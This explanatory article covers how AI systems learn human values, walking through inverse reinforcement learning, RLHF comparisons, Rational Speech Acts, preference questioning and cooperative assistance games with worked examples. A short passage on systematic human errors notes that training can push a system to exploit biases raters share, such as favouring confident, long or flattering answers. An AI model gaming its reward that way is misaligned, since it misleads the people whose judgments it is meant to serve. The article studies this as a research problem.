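# Learning human values from social reasoning and from debate

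## Why is it hard to learn what people value by watching or asking them?

Value learning is the study of how an artificial intelligence (AI) system can find out what people want. Researchers try to learn values from evidence because nobody has managed to write them down. People can often tell a good outcome from a bad one without being able to state the rule they used. The evidence is what people do, what they say and which of two results they pick. All of it is imperfect, because people choose things they later regret and confidently answer questions they have misunderstood. Some researchers address this by modelling how people reason and communicate, then using the model to infer what people want from their words and actions. Others change the conditions under which people judge, for instance by having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of them.

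### Values and reward functions

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) uses "human values" to mean whatever causes people to choose one option over another in each case, corrected by reflection and allowing for differences between groups. The phrase covers a person's full set of detailed preferences, so "happiness" or "loyalty" would be far too general. We can observe, at least indirectly, what moves people to choose today, but we usually can't observe what they would choose after reflection.

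Values are also hard to separate from facts. For example, a rule that mentions gender only works in a system that recognises gender accurately. Irving and Askell cite a study by Buolamwini and Gebru in which commercial gender classifiers had error rates of 1% on white men and up to 34% on black women.

To act on values, a machine needs them in numerical form. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or course of action, with higher numbers for better ones. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, define it over trajectories, or whole sequences of behaviour, so a robot's path across a room gets a single score. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) can then search for behaviour that scores well. Writing the function by hand is the hard part. Alexander (2018), in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, gives the example of a self-driving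 car, whose designer would have to list every behaviour that matters and decide exactly how much more a pedestrian counts than a stop sign.

### Working backwards from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning takes a person's behaviour and looks for the reward function that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed early methods for this, assuming that the person behaves optimally. Copying the behaviour directly would be simpler, but a machine that has only copied a driver's route is stuck when a road closes, while one that has learned what the driver cares about can plan a new route.

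Something has to connect the values to the behaviour, and that is the job of a human model: a formal account of how a person's values produce what they say, do or judge. The machine inverts the model to get from behaviour back to values. The most common human model is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality. It says that people choose better options more often, without always choosing the best one. In symbols:

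P(person chooses c) = exp(beta × value of c) / sum of exp(beta × value) over all the options

Beta measures how reliably the person picks what is better for them. At beta = 0 they choose at random, and when beta is large they almost always choose the best option.

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) use this formula in Bayes' theorem. The observer starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate reward function. The human model gives the likelihood, which is how probable the observed behaviour would be if a given candidate were the true one. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior, the observer's updated probabilities. They wanted a whole distribution because several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour.

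If someone chooses between two cafés whose values to her differ by 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that she goes to the one she values more when beta = 1, and a 95% chance when beta = 3. Only the difference in value matters, so adding ten to the value of both cafés doesn't change these probabilities.

Suppose an observer knows that the difference is 1 and that beta is 1, but not which café she prefers, and so starts at 50:50. She goes to A. The chance of her doing so was 73% if A is her favourite and 27% if B is. Since the starting odds were even, the observer now believes there is a 73% chance that A is her favourite. A second visit to A multiplies the odds by the same factor (about 2.7) and raises that probability to 88%. If she had gone to B the second time, the two visits would have cancelled out and returned the observer to 50:50.

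The conclusion depends on beta as well as on the visits. An observer who assumed beta = 3 would have reached 95% after seeing her walk into A once. The visit itself does not show which observer is right.

The method requires further assumptions about the person. Ramachandran and Amir assume she is trying to collect as much reward as she can, which rules out trying a new café just to see what it is like. They also assume her way of choosing stays the same over time, so she cannot get bored of A.

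One reason to use this formula is convenience. Ramachandran and Amir remark that their version of it is easy to reason with. There are also more principled arguments for it. Jeon and colleagues derive it as the most random way of choosing that still gets a person, on average, within a fixed margin of the best option. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites a derivation by Ortega and Braun, in which the person starts out indifferent between her options and has limited energy for finding out which are good. Beta measures that energy. According to the same paper, the formula is widely used to explain how people bet and how they look at advertisements.

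It also connects the model to a problem about irrelevant alternatives that the economist Gérard Debreu raised in 1960. If A is the better of the two cafés and beta = 1, B gets 27% of the visits. If an exact copy of A then opens next door, the formula gives B only 16%, even though the copy gives no one a reason to stop choosing B.

Jeon and colleagues show that many kinds of behaviour, not only purchases and visits, fit the same rule once the observer decides what the person was choosing between. If someone switches a robot off, the options were pressing the button and doing nothing, and the press is evidence that whatever the robot was about to do was worse than stopping. Demonstrating a task counts as choosing one trajectory from all those the person could have shown. But as they acknowledge, the observer has to guess the options. If café A was closed that morning, going to café B is very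 weak evidence of taste.

### Comparisons in the training of AI systems

Companies use the same kind of formula when they train language models on human preferences. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach behaviours that people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network then learned a reward function that would predict the answers. The predicted probability of preferring the first clip was exp(reward of the first) divided by the sum of exp(reward) for both clips, which is the café formula with beta set to 1. Statisticians call this two-option version the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper.

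Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person comparing two clips answers at random, because people still make some mistakes when one clip is obviously better. Under that assumption, the predicted chance that the person picks the clip with the higher reward never exceeds 95%, however large the gap in reward. The method could teach a backflip with about an hour of human feedback.

With language models, people compare two responses to the same prompt instead of two clips. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025, revised September 2026) reports that most preference tuning still uses Bradley–Terry models. RLHF is now one of several components of training, alongside tasks where a program can check the answer, and AI systems supply much of the feedback that once came only from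 people.

Interpreting these comparisons the same way as café visits assumes that a single scale of quality lies behind them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists ways this assumption fails. People can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when a different feature decides each comparison, and then no set of scores can put each winner above its loser. Raters also differ, so a single scale fitted to all of them may not describe any one of them.

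### Why choices and answers mislead

Noisy rationality allows for one kind of error, random slips, which become rarer as more is at stake. Many human errors don't fit this pattern. Suppose the woman in the example would much prefer café A but has never heard of it, so she goes to B every day. After two visits the observer is 88% sure that she prefers B, and after ten the observer is almost certain. More data makes the inference worse because every visit repeats the same mistake.

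Asking her which café she prefers would not help either. Irving and Askell give several reasons why people's direct answers can be unreliable. People may be biased, for example towards their own group, and their quick answers mostly reflect intuitions that they might reject after more deliberation. They may also lack the knowledge a question requires. Whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice, for instance, depends on both medicine and law, and the person answering may know neither. Some questions, such as how to design the best transit system for a city, also need more thought than anyone can give them in the time available.

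Their last reason is that what counts as correct may depend on the community. In a trust game, one player (the investor) hands money to another (the trustee), who decides how much to give back. In some communities the right thing may be to return at least half. A researcher could learn this by asking earlier players how much a trustee *should* return, but not by asking how much most trustees *do* return. The answer may be different in other communities, so an observer who averaged the answers of two communities could end up with a norm that neither holds, even though nobody made a mistake.

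People's comparisons of AI responses have similar problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgments that people make under instructions, time pressure and the influence of their culture, and warns that a rater may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. Lambert adds that raters can favour long answers, or answers that flatter the user's existing beliefs. He also leaves open whether paid raters follow their instructions or their own values, which matters if the aim is to learn a particular person's values.

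The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, classes such failings as systematic human errors, meaning errors that recur in a pattern. Random errors tend to cancel out when researchers average over many raters, but a bias that most raters share remains, and training can then push a system towards exploiting it.

An observer can try to include people's errors in the model of how they behave. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the Bayesian method can use any model of a person, including one of her irrationality, since each model gives a different likelihood. But the model has to be right. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if noisy rationality cannot explain what people do even when the observer knows their reward function, then inverting that model cannot recover the correct reward function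 from their behavior.

### What people would judge on reflection

Calling an answer mistaken assumes that a better one exists. In a thought experiment, Irving and Askell describe the better answer as the one a person would give if her biases were pointed out in a way that helped her avoid them, she had access to all the knowledge in the world, and she could think for as long as she liked. A machine should aim for that answer. Philosophers call the state in which she would give it reflective equilibrium.

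Stripping away people's errors to find their underlying values is an attractive idea, but it may not be coherent. Irving and Askell quote the economist Robert Sugden, who denies that a human being is a perfectly rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. If he is right, removing the errors may not reveal a settled set of values. Irving and Askell accept that it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people, and they expect individuals and cultures to disagree even after reaching it. When that happens, they want a machine to recognise the disagreement and either choose something reasonable on every view or hold off while people deliberate further. They admit that holding off is not always possible, since a driver whose brakes have failed, for example, must swerve one way or the other.

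A more practical version of the same problem arises when a model writes code for a judge who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. AISI uses the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of rewarding the right behaviour when people cannot efficiently judge it themselves, and the methods that address this problem go by the same name. These methods all try to reduce a hard judgment to easier ones that people can make reliably, perhaps with an AI assistant that checks details or a debate that exposes the weak points of an answer.

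### Two strategies

This leaves two ways to proceed. The first keeps the behaviour of the woman at café B as it is and improves the model of it. The observer considers what she knew, which options she thought she had, and whether she was trying to communicate something by her choice, then infers her values from a human model that includes all this. If the observer works out that she has never heard of A, her ten visits to B no longer count as evidence that she prefers B to A.

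The second strategy changes what she knows before she answers. Somebody tells her about A, somebody else objects that it is noisy, and she decides after hearing both. Irving and Askell change the question from "Do you prefer A or B?" to "Do you prefer A or B in light of argument S?" If the arguments have improved her answer, the observer can take it more or less at face value.

Modelling people and using debate both rely on assumptions about how people reason. Modelling requires a correct account of a person's mistakes, since the observer has to separate them from her preferences using the same few observations. Debate depends less on such an account, but the person judging it must find sound arguments more convincing than unsound ones, even on subjects where she could not have come up with either. Experiments are needed to test whether people reason this way, because a proof that debate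 works for an idealised person does not show that it works for real people.

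## How can a listener learn more about someone's wishes than their words state?

Someone who speaks, unlike someone who walks into a café, is usually trying to tell someone something, and she picks her words with a listener in mind. A listener who allows for this can learn from both the words she used and the ones she passed over. Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, give the example "Some of the students passed the exam". The sentence would still be true if all of them had passed, but most listeners conclude that some failed, because a speaker who knew that everyone had passed would have said "all". The conclusion is only probable, and the speaker can cancel it by adding "indeed, all of them did".

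The philosopher Paul Grice explained such inferences by treating talk as rational action. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating with them, and they infer from her wording what she wanted to convey. Grice described cooperation as a set of maxims that require speakers to be truthful, relevant, informative and clear. The maxims proved hard to turn into precise predictions. Goodman and Frank point out that such informal theories can predict the direction of an inference but not its strength.

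Rational Speech Acts (RSA) is a family of models that quantify Grice's idea. Frank and Goodman introduced it in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (*Science*, 2012). RSA replaces Grice's maxims with the single assumption that speakers tend to choose the words that will help the listener most. This is noisy rationality again, with words as the options and the listener's understanding as the value.

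### Ordering noodles

A restaurant serves spicy noodles, spicy soup and mild noodles. A diner wants one of them and may say only one word: "spicy", "mild", "noodles" or "soup". She says "spicy". Which dish should the waiter bring?

RSA starts with an imaginary waiter who takes words at face value, the literal listener. He rules out every dish that the word does not fit and keeps his prior beliefs about the rest:

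L0(dish | word) ∝ (1 if the word is true of the dish, otherwise 0) × P(dish)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the numbers must be rescaled to add up to 1. If all three dishes are equally likely to begin with, a literal listener who hears "spicy" gives spicy noodles and spicy soup a probability of 1/2 each. "Noodles" also leaves him with two dishes, and "soup" and "mild" each leave only one.

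The speaker wants this literal listener to end up with the right dish. A word is worth more to her the more probability he will give to that dish after hearing it, and worth less if it takes effort to say:

S1(word | dish) ∝ exp(beta × [log L0(dish | word) − cost of the word])

With beta = 1 and no costs, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, so she picks each word in proportion to the literal listener's chance of getting her dish right. If she wants the soup, "soup" gives him a 100% chance and "spicy" gives him 50%, so she says "soup" twice as often as "spicy".

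| She wants | "spicy" | "noodles" | "soup" | "mild" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spicy noodles | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Spicy soup | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Mild noodles | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The real waiter is a pragmatic listener, meaning that he assumes she chose her word to be informative. He inverts the speaker model with Bayes' theorem:

L1(dish | word) ∝ S1(word | dish) × P(dish)

He has heard "spicy", so he compares the 1/2 in the first row with the 1/3 in the second. Rescaled to add up to 100%, these give a 60% chance that the diner wants noodles and a 40% chance of soup. Noodles are more likely because a diner who wanted soup would probably have said "soup", while one who wanted spicy noodles had no word that would identify the dish.

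A more sophisticated diner expects the waiter to reason this way. If she wants soup, she knows that saying "spicy" gives her only a 40% chance of getting it, so she says it with probability 0.4/1.4, or about 29%. A waiter who allows for that reaches odds of about 64:36. Further levels of this reasoning add less and less, and at beta = 1 the odds never go beyond two to one.

The online textbook chapter *Introducing the Rational Speech Act framework* works through the same calculation with coloured shapes instead of dishes. Frank and Goodman had also used shapes. In their version, a speaker's chance of using a word is inversely proportional to the number of objects it fits, which gives the same figures as the table. When they asked people to bet on which object a speaker meant, the average bets closely matched the model's predictions, with a correlation of 0.99.

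### What the waiter takes for granted

The 60:40 estimate depends on several things the waiter has not observed, including beta. If beta is 3 instead of 1, a soup-lover says "spicy" only one time in nine, and the waiter's confidence in noodles rises to 82%.

His prior also affects what he infers. If the restaurant is known for its soup and he initially thinks spicy soup twice as likely as spicy noodles, then after hearing "spicy" he still favours soup, 57:43. The word shifts him towards noodles, but not enough to make them the more likely choice. (This calculation follows Frank and Goodman in giving the literal listener no such prior knowledge.)

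The effort of saying a word can cancel this inference. Suppose the soup's name is hard to pronounce, which makes diners half as inclined to use it. A soup-lover is then equally likely to say the name or "spicy", so hearing "spicy" again leaves the waiter at 50:50 between the soup and the noodles.

The most fragile assumption is about which words she could have used. If she is a foreign visitor who has never learned the word "soup", she has to say "spicy" whenever she wants the soup. When she wants spicy noodles, she still says "spicy" only half the time. Hearing "spicy" should now favour soup by two to one, but a waiter who doesn't know she lacks the word will lean towards noodles. The observer had the same problem with the closed café.

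RSA can represent many such complications once someone has thought of them. Goodman and Frank describe versions in which the speaker is unsure of the facts, cares about only one aspect of the situation, or wants to be kind as well as informative. In other versions, the listener is unsure what the speaker's topic is or how she is using a word, and infers these together with her meaning. This lets RSA handle hyperbole, where the listener infers how the speaker feels instead of believing the literal claim.

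### From the dish to the reason for choosing it

So far the waiter has only been trying to find out what to bring tonight. An assistant that will order for the same woman next week, from another menu, needs to know what she likes about the dish. Nothing in RSA requires the hidden variable to be an object on the table, so it can just as well be her reward function:

P(reward function | words, options) ∝ P(words | reward function, options) × P(reward function)

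This is Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning applied to words instead of café visits. The new part is the human model, which has to describe how a person with given preferences would talk.

Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, built such a model for booking flights. Earlier methods used a request like "the JetBlue flight" only to identify which flight the customer meant, then inferred what preferences would make that flight the best one. If the JetBlue flight was expensive, the machine might conclude that she liked expensive flights. But she said "the JetBlue flight" rather than "the expensive flight", which suggests that she cared about the airline.

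Their model therefore gives speakers two motives, which it mixes with a weight *a* that they call nearsightedness:

P(words | preferences, options) = a × P_action(words | preferences, options) + (1 − a) × P_reward(words | preferences)

The action part covers words the speaker chooses to get the listener to pick the right flight now, much as in the noodles example. The reward part covers words that describe what the speaker likes in general.

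Suppose the diner says "spicy" while pointing at the spicy noodles, and the waiter wonders whether she loves spice or loves noodles. If she is only identifying the dish, either kind of person would say "spicy" half the time, so he learns nothing about her from the word. If she is describing her tastes, suppose a spice-lover would say "spicy" nine times in ten and a noodle-lover one time in ten. With *a* at one half, she is equally likely to be doing either, so the overall chance of hearing "spicy" is 70% from a spice-lover and 30% from a noodle-lover. If the waiter began at even odds, he is now 70% sure that she loves spice.

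### Booking flights for a stranger

To test the model, Lin and colleagues paired online workers as customer and assistant. Each customer received a made-up preference weight between −1 and 1 for each of eight flight features, such as airline, price and number of stops. The pair saw three flights, and the customer described the best one in her own words. In later rounds, with new flights, the assistant could either book one or ask for another description. A correct booking earned 25 points, asking for another description lost 20 and a wrong booking lost 100, so customers had a reason to say things that would also help in later rounds. The dataset, FlightPref, contains 2,568 messages from 813 games.

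The machine then took the assistant's place and updated its estimate of the customer's preferences after each message. The researchers checked how often the estimate correctly predicted her favourite in each of 1,000 new sets of three flights, where random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Model | Correct choice among new flights |
|---|---|
| Action part only | 52.8% |
| Reward part only | 57.8% |
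| Both parts | 59.1% |
| No speaker model, two versions | 52.7% and 53.6% |

Most of the improvement over the older approach comes from learning from how customers describe their tastes. Learning from the flights they ask for as well adds another 1.3 points, a small but statistically significant gain. Customers tend to mention their strongest preferences straight away and then repeat them, so their descriptions are most informative at the start. Each new flight they ask for gives some information about all eight features, including ones they never mention, so the evidence from their requests keeps accumulating.

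The last row of the table shows versions of the model that leave out the pragmatic step. They infer preferences directly from the message, without estimating how likely a person with those preferences would have been to say this rather than something else. The full model scores five to six points higher than these versions. However, Lin and colleagues describe them as alternatives to the reward-only model, which scores 57.8%, nearer four or five points higher.

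An accuracy of 59% is modest. A model given the exact values of three of the eight weights, and no information about the others, would get 60%. One difficulty is comprehension, since the component that identifies which flight a message refers to is right only 74% of the time. Another is telling the two motives apart. If the program could always tell which of the two single-part models to use in a given round, accuracy would rise to 62.9%. The test also favored the method somewhat. Lin and colleagues evaluated it on the 91 games in which customer and assistant had communicated best, and the customers were reading their preferences off a screen, while people who have to work out what they want may describe it less well.

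### Instructions and descriptions

How general a remark is meant to be depends on what the speaker expects the listener to do with it. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) studies this with the example of a guide helping a tourist pick mushrooms. The guide can give an instruction ("take the spotted red one") or a description ("spotted mushrooms are worth +1"). An instruction can lead the tourist to the best choice in the current patch, but a literal listener who reaches a patch without that mushroom can only pick at random. A description may not settle the current choice, but it is still useful in other patches.

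Their speaker cares about the reward the tourist ends up with, and weighs the present patch against later ones according to a horizon H, the number of patches the tourist will visit:

Value of saying something = (1/H) × reward in this patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in future patches

When the horizon H is 1, only the visible patch counts. When H is 4, three quarters of the weight is on unseen patches. In simulations, the speaker moves from instructions to descriptions as the horizon grows. With a long enough horizon, she talks about green mushrooms even when there are none in the visible patch, because green is the feature that matters most across all patches.

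The pragmatic listener reasons backward from what this speaker says. When he hears "take the spotted red one", he infers which feature values would have made that the best thing to say. He may not know the guide's horizon, but he can infer it along with the values, since an instruction suggests that she was thinking of this patch and a description suggests that she was looking further ahead.

Sumers and colleagues then asked people to be the guide. After screening, 99 participants advised 28 tourists each, choosing from menus of instructions and descriptions. Each tourist's itinerary showed one, two or four patches. Participants mostly gave instructions when it showed one patch and descriptions when it showed more, as the model predicted. The researchers gave the resulting 2,772 messages to different listeners and calculated how well each would do in future patches, where the best possible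 average is 1.75.

| Listener | Average reward in future patches |
|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 |
| Pragmatic, knows the true H | 0.93 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 |

Oddly, the listener who had to infer the horizon did slightly better than the one who knew it. Participants did not follow the theory exactly, and a listener who considers several horizons can partly compensate for that.

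Compared with taking messages literally, pragmatic inference added 0.42 per instruction but lost 0.07 per description. The loss comes from a mistake in the speaker model, which assumes that a guide cares only about results and will exaggerate if that makes the tourist more likely to pick the right mushroom. Such a guide might call spotted mushrooms +2 when they are really +1. The pragmatic listener therefore doesn't fully believe the number he hears, but the participants nearly always told the truth, so taking their descriptions literally worked better.

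### Reading too much into a remark

A pragmatic listener draws stronger conclusions than a literal one, so he can make larger mistakes if he is wrong about the speaker. A companion paper by the same group, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), simulates a guide who thinks only about the visible patch and a listener who assumes she is also thinking about future ones. He treats her advice about one patch as advice about mushrooms in general, and does worse in future patches than a listener who takes her literally. Similarly, if the diner said "spicy" only to identify her dish, an assistant that took it as a general preference would wrongly order her spicy food at later meals. A listener who infers how far ahead the guide is thinking, instead of assuming it, is more cautious and avoids the loss.

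Overestimating the horizon does not always make a pragmatic listener worse than a literal one. In the experiment, even the listener who always assumed H = 4 beat the literal one by 0.12. Two differences between the tests may explain the apparent conflict with the simulations. The simulated guide always had a horizon of 1, so a longer assumption was wrong every time, while the experiment's participants advised a mixture of tourists, and an assumption of 4 was right for some of them. The experiment's listeners also assumed that the guide chose less reliably (a beta of 3, against 10 in the simulations), which made them less confident in their inferences.

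### Words and actions together

People who need help often act and speak at the same time, and their actions and words can clarify each other. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, CLIPS, that uses both. In one test problem, a player is trying to reach one of four coloured gems behind locked doors and says "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys. A listener can tell from her path which gem she is probably after, and so which key she means.

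CLIPS assumes that she has made a joint plan for herself and her assistant. She acts on her own part of the plan, with the usual noise, and mentions a few important steps aloud. For every possible goal, the program works out how likely her movements and her words would be under a plan for reaching it:

P(goal, plan | actions, words) ∝ P(goal, plan) × P(her actions | plan) × P(her words | plan)

A language model supplies the last term by estimating how probable the sentence is as a way of expressing the planned steps, so she can phrase the request however she likes. The speaker model is simpler than RSA's. It assumes that she mentions a random selection of important steps without calculating how the listener will interpret them, which avoids recursive reasoning about what each person thinks the other is thinking.

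The assistant leaves its own actions out of the calculation. If it treated them as part of her plan, then after standing still it would take its stillness as evidence that she needed no help.

CLIPS infers how likely each possible goal is for the person it is helping, then picks the action that minimizes her expected effort across those goals. This lets it help while her goal is still uncertain. If she asks it to unlock a red door and there are two, it unlocks the one that leads to both of the gems she might want. If she asks for one red key but will need two, it brings both.

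On 30 such problems, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 74% using both her words and her actions, 55% using only her words, and 31% using only her actions. The average human rater gave it 67%, and CLIPS's inferences about her goal correlated at 0.93 with the raters' average. CLIPS was also tested in a simulated household, where someone sets out three plates and asks for "the forks and knives" without saying how many. There it gave the true goal an average probability of 63% using both sources, 37% using words alone, and 25% using actions alone.

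These worlds are small, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote the test problems themselves to cover the kinds of ambiguity they were interested in. The program checks every possible goal and plan, which becomes impossible when there are too many. It also never asks a question, even when the answer would resolve the ambiguity. They compared the program with GPT-4V, which scored 29%, little better than guessing among the four gems. GPT-4V is an early OpenAI model that can read images, so its score is weak evidence about current models.

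### Language models as listeners

The older models could only compare a remark with a short list of alternatives. Sumers and colleagues gave participants a menu of remarks, and Lin and colleagues compared each message with a fixed set of short messages from their training data. A language model is trained on enough text to estimate how likely almost any sentence is in almost any situation, so researchers have kept the Bayesian structure and used a language model to estimate these probabilities, which nobody could write by hand. *Where and What* (2026) does this for shopping conversations. Its model of the user gives the probability that someone who wants a certain item would say what this user has said, and Bayes' theorem turns that into a probability for each item. Computing the probability of what the user said exactly is intractable because a person might say so many things.

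Other methods let the language model do the whole inference and record the result in ordinary language. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) starts from the fact that people leave out of an instruction whatever they expect the listener to know. A household robot watches a few demonstrations by a particular user, states the preference behind them in words, and applies it to vague instructions in new rooms. CLIPR, the system in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), learns such preferences through conversation and stores them as rules. It needs examples in which several actions would satisfy the request and only the user's taste decides between them, and it assumes that preferences stay stable while the system is in use.

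It is less clear whether language models are good pragmatic listeners without such help. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) cites some studies that found pragmatic abilities in them and others that found large gaps. It examines whether a model can drop an inference that turns out to be wrong, as a person does on hearing "indeed, all of them did". *PragReST* (2026) says that models still struggle with pragmatic inference, but the studies it cites date from 2023 to 2025 and provide little evidence about the newest systems. In its remedy, which is similar in spirit to RSA, the model generates its own practice problems and trains on reasoning about what the speaker could have said instead, without labels from people or answers from a stronger model.

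*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) tested whether language models could uncover a user's unstated preferences in three conversational tasks, with another language model playing the user. The models generally succeeded, but how well they did varied a good deal with the task.

### Asking instead of guessing

The waiter at 60:40 could simply say "Noodles or soup?" Choosing good questions is a problem in its own right, and the usual approach is to look for the question with the highest expected information gain:

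Expected information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the answer

Uncertainty is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. At 60:40, the waiter's uncertainty is 0.97 bits. Asking "Noodles or soup?" removes all of it if the diner answers correctly. "Spicy or mild?" wouldn't reduce it, because she has already told him. If the restaurant is noisy and he mishears one answer in ten, the gain from the first question drops to about 0.51 bits. So this calculation also needs a human model, this time of how people answer questions.

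The simplest way to make a language model ask about a user's preferences is to prompt it to do so. The baseline in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) is a prompt that tells the model to ask one clear question at a time, offer a scale where possible, and finish with a profile containing only preferences the user gave evidence for. *BED-LLM* (2025) instead uses expected information gain to choose the questions. To test it on film preferences, the researchers wrote 200 descriptions of people's tastes and had a language model answer as each person would. The questions chosen this way led to better-rated recommendations than prompting alone did. The advantage was clearest when the questioning and answering models came from different families, which is closer to questioning a human user.

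*GUIDE* (2026) combines questions with free conversation. It keeps many candidate sets of preferences, each with a probability. It ranks several types of question by expected information gain, and a language model writes out only the top-ranked one, which saves computation. When the user compares two things she cares about, GUIDE updates the probabilities with the Bradley–Terry formula. When she writes something in her own words, it scores how well each candidate fits the remark and updates the same probabilities. It can also look ahead and choose a question that reveals little by itself but makes a better follow-up possible. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes several similar earlier systems, including GATE, in which a model learns what a user wants through open-ended conversation.

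Simulated users may make these methods look easier than they are. A language model playing a film fan is given a paragraph stating her tastes, so it can always give a correct answer. Real people may not know what drives their choices. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 1,396 people who said how much seven qualities of an AI response mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses. Features the survey did not mention, such as length, formatting and refusal language, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text-based measures of the seven qualities.

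An assistant could therefore have asked these people about their priorities, recorded their answers perfectly, and still predicted their ratings badly. The ratings were not necessarily a better guide to what they wanted, however. Someone who gives higher marks to longer responses may really prefer them, or may unknowingly treat length as a sign of care.

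## How can a machine learn from people who act in order to teach it?

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a person does a task as efficiently as she can while the machine watches. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) use the example of making coffee to show where this assumption fails. A woman making coffee for herself takes the quickest way to a full cup. If she is showing a robot how to do it, she may also open the cupboard where she keeps the spare coffee, a detour that makes no sense if she is assumed to be working as efficiently as possible.

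One proposal treats learning from a person as a cooperative game between her and a robot, called an assistance game or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The game consists of possible states of the world, actions for each player, a rule for how those actions change the state, and a reward function. The reward function contains a parameter, θ (theta), which represents what the person wants. She knows θ, but the robot has only a prior over its possible values. At each step, both players act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward, determined by the person's reward function.

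She has an incentive to teach and the robot has an incentive to learn, without either being told to, because both get more reward once the robot has worked out θ. The robot also doesn't adopt her desires as its own. If she wants coffee in the morning, it aims for her to have some rather than wanting coffee itself.

### When teaching pays

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a person and a robot each move once. The person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

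Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly more. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot expects anyone with θ below 0.5 to do this, so its average estimate of θ is 0.25, and it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less. But the robot concludes that she values the two equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

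A robot that expects efficient behaviour therefore gives her a reason to behave inefficiently. She should make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, and a robot that knows this has to reinterpret her choice. In this game the new interpretation doesn't change what the robot makes, so neither of them has a reason to adjust again.

The same thing happened in simulations where a person steered a robot around a map and the robot then had to act alone. To be efficient, the person steered the robot straight to the best spot and kept it there, but to teach, the person took it to both good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the robot did better after the teaching demonstrations.

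### Beliefs about beliefs

In most games the reasoning continues without end. The robot needs a belief about the person's goal. To predict what the robot will do, the person needs a belief about the robot's belief, and the robot then needs a belief about that belief, and so on.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this by supposing that the two players agree on a complete strategy before the human learns her goal. The robot then only has to track the state of the world and its own probabilities for θ. Coordinating this way gives the best result the pair could achieve. But real users have not agreed on a strategy with their robots, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave open how two independent players would arrive at one.

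Psychologists had already studied a version of this problem in teaching. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe a teacher who picks helpful examples and a learner who knows that the teacher is doing so:

P_teacher(example | idea) ∝ P_learner(idea | example)^α

P_learner(idea | example) ∝ P_teacher(example | idea) × P(idea)

The exponent α plays the same role as beta. The teacher and learner formulas closely resemble those for the speaker and listener in Rational Speech Acts, but here each formula depends on the other, and there is no literal listener to start from. A solution is a fixed point, meaning a way of teaching and a way of learning, each suited to the other, that further reasoning would not change.

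The noodle restaurant has one too, at the 2:1 odds on noodles that the waiter approached level by level. Suppose he starts with those odds instead. A diner who knows this says "spicy" half the time if she wants spicy noodles and a quarter of the time if she wants soup, so 2:1 is exactly right. Neither of them has to reason through the levels, and Shafto and colleagues stress that people might reach such a solution without any explicit "I think that you think" reasoning.

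Students played a guessing game that tested the model. Eighteen of them saw a rectangle and marked points inside or outside it to help a learner guess where it was. After adjustment for area, 87% of the inside points were in the corners, and nearly all the outside points were close to the edge, as the model predicted. Students who believed a teacher had chosen the points tended to draw rectangles with the inside points in the corners. The experiment didn't pair teachers with learners, so it tested the teaching and learning halves of the model separately.

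### Closing the loop

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) builds this kind of fixed point into the assistance game. In its model, the person is pedagogic, meaning that she chooses actions partly for what they will teach, and the robot is pragmatic, meaning that it interprets her actions with that in mind. She teaches only as far as it helps the task go well, whereas Shafto's teacher values the learner's understanding for its own sake.

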